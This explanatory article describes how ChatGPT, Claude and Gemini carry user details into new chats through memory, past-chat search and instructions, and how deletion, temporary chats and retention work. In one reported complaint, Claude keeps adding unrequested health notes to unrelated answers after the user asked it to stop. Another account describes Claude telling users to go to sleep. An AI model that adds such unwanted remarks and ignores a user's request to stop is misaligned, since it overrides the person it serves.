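Some requests need nothing from the old chat. The Lisbon traveller can ask about a birthday present in a new one and describe their father. To continue planning the trip, they need to carry over the goal, the constraints and the results worth keeping, and then add the next request. They could write something like this:

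"I'm going to Lisbon for three days and want to spend less than €600. I'm allergic to shellfish. I've chosen this hotel and these three restaurants. What should I pack?"

The message leaves out the career plan and the sketchbook. If the traveller still wants to visit the tile museum, they can name it without repeating the comment that a future designer will love it. The walk past the painted shop signs is harder to handle because the traveller liked it. They could leave it out until they need directions, or mention only the streets.

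Putting all the details into one message also matters. A user who opens a new chat and then adds the budget, the allergy and the hotel one at a time recreates the conditions in which the models Laban and colleagues tested did badly.

#### Summaries written by the old chat

Laban and colleagues suggest telling the old chat, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pasting its answer into a new one. They didn't test this directly. Their good results with a single message came from a list of the original pieces, not from a model's summary of a conversation.

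Asking for a summary of "everything" won't help a user remove a detail like the career plan, because the request covers that too. The model also writes the summary with the whole old chat in its context, so it could restate the plan as a taste for design, as compaction can. AC3's reviewer had a similar weakness when it could see the chatbot's replies.

Liu and colleagues print a sample of their mediator's rules, which could make an aside more prominent. The mediator must gather all the contextual details the user provided, ignore the AI's responses, and remove conversational phrases such as "by the way". If the traveller had written "by the way, I'm planning to become a graphic designer", the mediator might keep the plan but delete the words that marked it as an aside. The answering model would then receive the plan as a plain fact, alongside the budget and the allergy. The mediator would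 also discard the hotel and restaurants, because they came from the chatbot. These rules suit ordinary chats less well than the test tasks, where nearly everything the user says is relevant.

A narrower request is safer. The traveller could ask for a list of only the trip's goal, the limits they set and the decisions they made. They should then read the list and delete anything that doesn't belong. This check is the main advantage over asking the model to drop a detail in the same chat. If the list includes a line such as "Leaving aside your design plans", the traveller can delete it before any model receives it again.

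All this takes effort, and Laban and colleagues call their own advice cumbersome. They report that some users of Cursor, a coding tool, habitually start new chats whenever they can. Restarting early is easier because there is less to carry over.

### Details that come back weeks later

A Claude user's complaint from around June 2026 suggests that starting a new chat isn't always enough. The user had once mentioned not eating during a stomach bug. The user said Claude was still adding notes about their health to unrelated answers weeks later, even though they had asked it to stop.

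Stored memory is an obvious possible cause. At the time, Claude's memory feature summarised conversations after they ended, and a summary could have recorded one bad day as a lasting fact about the user's eating. The feature could also have summarised the conversation in which the user told Claude to stop. Claude might also have found the remark by searching past chats, or the user might have continued in the same chat, where the remark was still in the transcript.

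Alternatively, the notes may have had little to do with the stomach bug. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep. One expert it interviewed suggested that a nearly full context might encourage closing phrases such as "good night", but said Anthropic would have to do more research to find the definitive reason. A model that brings up sleep unprompted might bring up food in the same way. A note that mentioned the stomach bug would be good evidence that Claude had received the old remark, but a general reminder to eat properly would not.

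Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained this case publicly. On 25 August 2026, about two months after the complaint, it changed how Claude's memory works. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves short notes by topic during a chat but by default leaves out sensitive subjects such as health. The announcement doesn't present this as a response to the complaint. If a stored note was the cause, the new default should prevent similar cases.

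The default also leaves out health details that users would want Claude to keep. Claude's memory covers a user's role and professional context, so it could save the Lisbon traveller's career plan. But unless they turned on sensitive topics, it would leave out their shellfish allergy, which matters more for planning meals.

Other users have had similar experiences with details that aren't sensitive. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes making a pretend stock investment with a chatbot and making clear that it was just for fun. Almost six months later, Grush asked a related question while planning real investments. The chatbot had retained the pretend investment but not the explanation that it was a game, and it reported how much the stock had gained.

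In *What Claude Saw Below*, a user gave Claude an open-ended prompt and regenerated the reply several times. Names, events and work projects from Claude's saved memory kept appearing in the answers. Regenerating a reply doesn't remove stored notes from the context.

### What a new chat can still receive

Chat products carry information into new chats in several ways. Saved memories are notes about the user, kept separately from the chats. Some products also draw on past chats, either by keeping a running summary or by searching them when a question seems related. Many add the user's standing instructions, and some can read files or email. Whether deleting the old chat removes a detail depends on where the detail is stored.

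| Product | What can bring the detail into a new chat | After the user deletes the old chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, saved files, connected apps | A saved memory from that chat can remain, and so can saved files |
| Claude | Memory topics, searches of past chats on paid plans, personal preferences | Memory entries from that chat remain until the user deletes them |
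| Gemini | Past chats, saved instructions, connected apps | Gemini stops using that chat, but other chats, instructions or apps may still contain the detail |

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a "Don't mention this again" option that some users can select beside an item in the memory summary. The option, which seems designed to counter fixation, reduces future references to the item without deleting its source.

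To remove a remembered detail fully from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off isn't enough, because the old chats stay in the user's history and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. The summary can omit details that ChatGPT still uses, so a detail missing from it may still affect replies. ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised reply, such as an old chat, below the reply, but that list can also be incomplete.

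#### Claude

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that under Claude's older memory system, which a small number of organisations still use, information from a deleted chat leaves the memory summary within 24 hours. Under the current system, deleting the chat is not enough, and the user has to delete the note from a list of topics or tell Claude to forget it. A request to forget takes effect in the next conversation, so the detail may still come up in the current one.

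Users can also pause or reset memory. Pausing keeps the existing notes for later, while resetting permanently deletes all of them, including those for separate projects.

#### Gemini

Gemini's memory relies on past chats, so deleting the chat that contains a detail does more to remove it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. If a connected app such as Gmail contains the same information, the user also has to disconnect the app, according to Google's instructions for Personal Intelligence. Deleting the email instead may not affect Gemini's answers for days.

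The notice also warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies. Claude's default is different, and OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks. A passing mention of a stomach bug may therefore be more likely to carry over to a later chat in Gemini, although nobody seems to have compared the three.

### Temporary chats and how long deleted text lasts

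A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories and custom instructions if it is set to "Personalized", according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. To leave them out, the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. Notebookcheck found this choice on a free account in late August 2026, so older advice to use a temporary chat may omit this step.

Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says Claude can still read the user's personal preferences, including any career plan described there. Users can instead turn memory off for a single ordinary chat before it begins. This also stops Claude from searching past chats, but the new chat stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it in later chats.

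In Gemini, users with Personal Intelligence can turn it off for a single chat, or regenerate one reply with "Try without personalization". If they turn it off partway through, Gemini can still use what came earlier in that chat.

Users can also use these options to find out where a detail comes from. They can send the same request in several ordinary new chats and in several chats without stored information. If the detail appears only in the ordinary chats, it probably comes from memory. If Claude adds health notes in both kinds of chat, a stored note about a stomach bug is probably not the cause, as long as the user's preferences don't mention health.

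Companies keep some text after it disappears from the user's screen. OpenAI may keep temporary chats and logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Deleted chats have a similar limit, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists security and legal obligations among the exceptions. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, but if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

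A stored copy can't cause fixation unless the product gives it to the model. OpenAI describes one exception to its personalisation settings, in which ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Most users are more likely to bring a detail back by accident, for example by saving a temporary ChatGPT conversation to keep a useful answer. The conversation then becomes a regular chat, and if memory is on, ChatGPT can draw on everything they mentioned in it.
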